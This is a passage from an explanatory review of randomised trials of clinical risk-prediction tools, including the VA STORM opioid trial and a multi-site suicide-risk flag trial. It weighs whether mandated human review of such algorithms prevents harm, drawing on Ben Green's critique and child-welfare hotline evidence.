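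*Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, by Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site starts under the old arrangement and sites switch to the new one in random order. The analysis covered 44,042 patients whose STORM scores fell between the top 1% and the top 5%, across all 140 medical centres. STORM scored every patient, and the trial varied whether they received the "very high" label and the required review that came with it. The trial therefore comes close to providing the missing comparison between required review and no required review.

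The mandate raised the share of patients with a documented review from 4.2% to 29.8%, but about seven in ten still had no documented review during the roughly four-month follow-up.

Patients under the mandate had lower odds of dying from any cause (odds ratio 0.78, 95% CI 0.65 to 0.94). Strombotne and colleagues found no detectable effect on the nine kinds of serious event the trial set out to measure, including overdoses, falls and suicide-related events. They suggest that reviews may have led staff to record more events, hiding a real reduction, whereas deaths are recorded whether or not anyone reviews the patient.

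There are good reasons to be cautious about the mortality benefit. The researchers added mortality as an outcome after the trial had started. Before adjustment, the death rates were almost the same, at 6.7% without the mandate and 6.9% with it, so the benefit appears only once the statistical model accounts for timing, hospital and patients' characteristics. A stepped-wedge trial needs some such adjustment, because more patients come under the mandate as time passes, but the result then depends heavily on the model being right. Opioid care was also changing, and *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* describes a rapid fall in opioid prescribing across the system after an earlier safety initiative.

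The effect is also surprisingly large. If 6.9% of patients died under the mandate and the odds ratio is correct, roughly 8.7% would have died without it, or 18 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Documented reviews rose by 256 per 1,000 patients. If the reviews alone explained the difference, every 14 extra reviews would have prevented one death within about four months. It seems more likely that the label changed care in other ways, that the true effect is smaller, or both.

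### When review may do harm

Two further analyses of the STORM trial point in opposite directions. In *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, Li, Barr and colleagues (2023) studied 10,685 patients on long-term opioids. Under the mandate, clinicians were 11.2 percentage points less likely to stop the drugs, and patients' risk of death was 3.3 points lower.

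But patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder had higher odds of dying within 90 days under the mandate (odds ratio 1.74, 95% CI 1.06 to 2.87). The physician Darius Rastegar suggests that clinicians may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly, or had too little support to offer these patients.

Neither analysis was the trial's main one, and chance may explain part of the difference between the results. The mandate could also have changed which patients were diagnosed with opioid use disorder, making the groups less comparable. Still, a plausible explanation for both results is that review helps patients when it keeps them in care and harms them when it prompts an abrupt change. Reviewing a suicide-risk flag could cause similar harm if an anxious clinician admitted a patient who then avoided services after discharge.

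The trial also tested whether stronger wording makes a mandate work better. Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, report that some hospitals received a version of the policy with added language about oversight and accountability, while others received one without it. The added language was not associated with serious events or deaths. Patients at hospitals that did not receive it were more likely to get a review, which the researchers had not expected. This result gives legislators reason to doubt that a stricter rule will produce more reviews.

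### The trial in three health systems

A trial at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, HealthPartners and Henry Ford Health is testing the conflict trigger described earlier. It should provide the first randomised evidence on whether using a suicide-risk model in mental health clinics reduces suicide attempts. Stumbo and colleagues planned to include more than 50 clinics and about 395,000 patients over two and a half years. The clinics begin with usual care and start using the flag in two or three randomly ordered waves, three to six months apart.

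The main outcome is a fatal or non-fatal suicide attempt within 90 or 180 days of a visit. Researchers will identify attempts from health records and insurance claims and deaths from government records, so they will miss attempts for which nobody sought care. They will also track whether patients received safety plans, follow-up contact and psychotherapy, because they expect identification to help patients only through the care that follows.

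The protocol gives July 2025 as the expected end of enrolment, which would put the last 180-day follow-up in early 2026. A limited search found no published results.

A positive result would not show whether required review itself prevents harm. Clinics in the comparison period have no flag, so the trial tests the flag and the expected assessment together, as the REACH VET evaluations did. Usual care is also unusually good at the three sites. All of them already use structured questions about suicide and safety planning, and HealthPartners has used the same model in its health plan's care management since 2019. A small difference might therefore understate how much the model could help in a clinic with weaker routines.

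The trial may also have too little statistical power to detect a modest effect. The protocol gives an expected rate of attempts within 90 days of 0.6% and states that the trial has enough power to detect an absolute difference of 1.5 percentage points, but a rate of 0.6% can't fall that far. The 1.5-point difference may refer to flagged patients, whose rate would be higher, or to some other measure, but the protocol doesn't explain it.

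### Human oversight in other fields

Outside health care, the best-known case against relying on human review is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do the checking these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty tools. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts a tool.

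Green's argument applies readily to a clinic whose only safeguard is a therapist's signature, and to insurers whose doctors sign denials in batches. But removing the reviewer would not necessarily make patients safer, because someone who catches a quarter of a tool's errors still prevents harm if she wrongly changes few of its good decisions. Green's criticism is strongest where a service would not have used the tool without the promise of review, because weak review then exposes patients to a tool they would otherwise have avoided.

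Evidence from child welfare is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline staff in a US county who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Software gave them a risk score to help them decide, but a technical fault sometimes made it display the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

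This happened in real work, with errors that nobody had planted, so it is better evidence about practice than most of the vignette experiments. But the researchers judged the displayed scores against what the software should have calculated, and did not show that children came to less harm.

The hotline staff could check the score against what the caller had told them and against the family's records. A psychiatrist who has just interviewed a patient can make a similar check, and might well notice if a software fault had made a risk score absurdly low. An insurer's doctor who sees only a diagnosis code lacks the information to make such a check.
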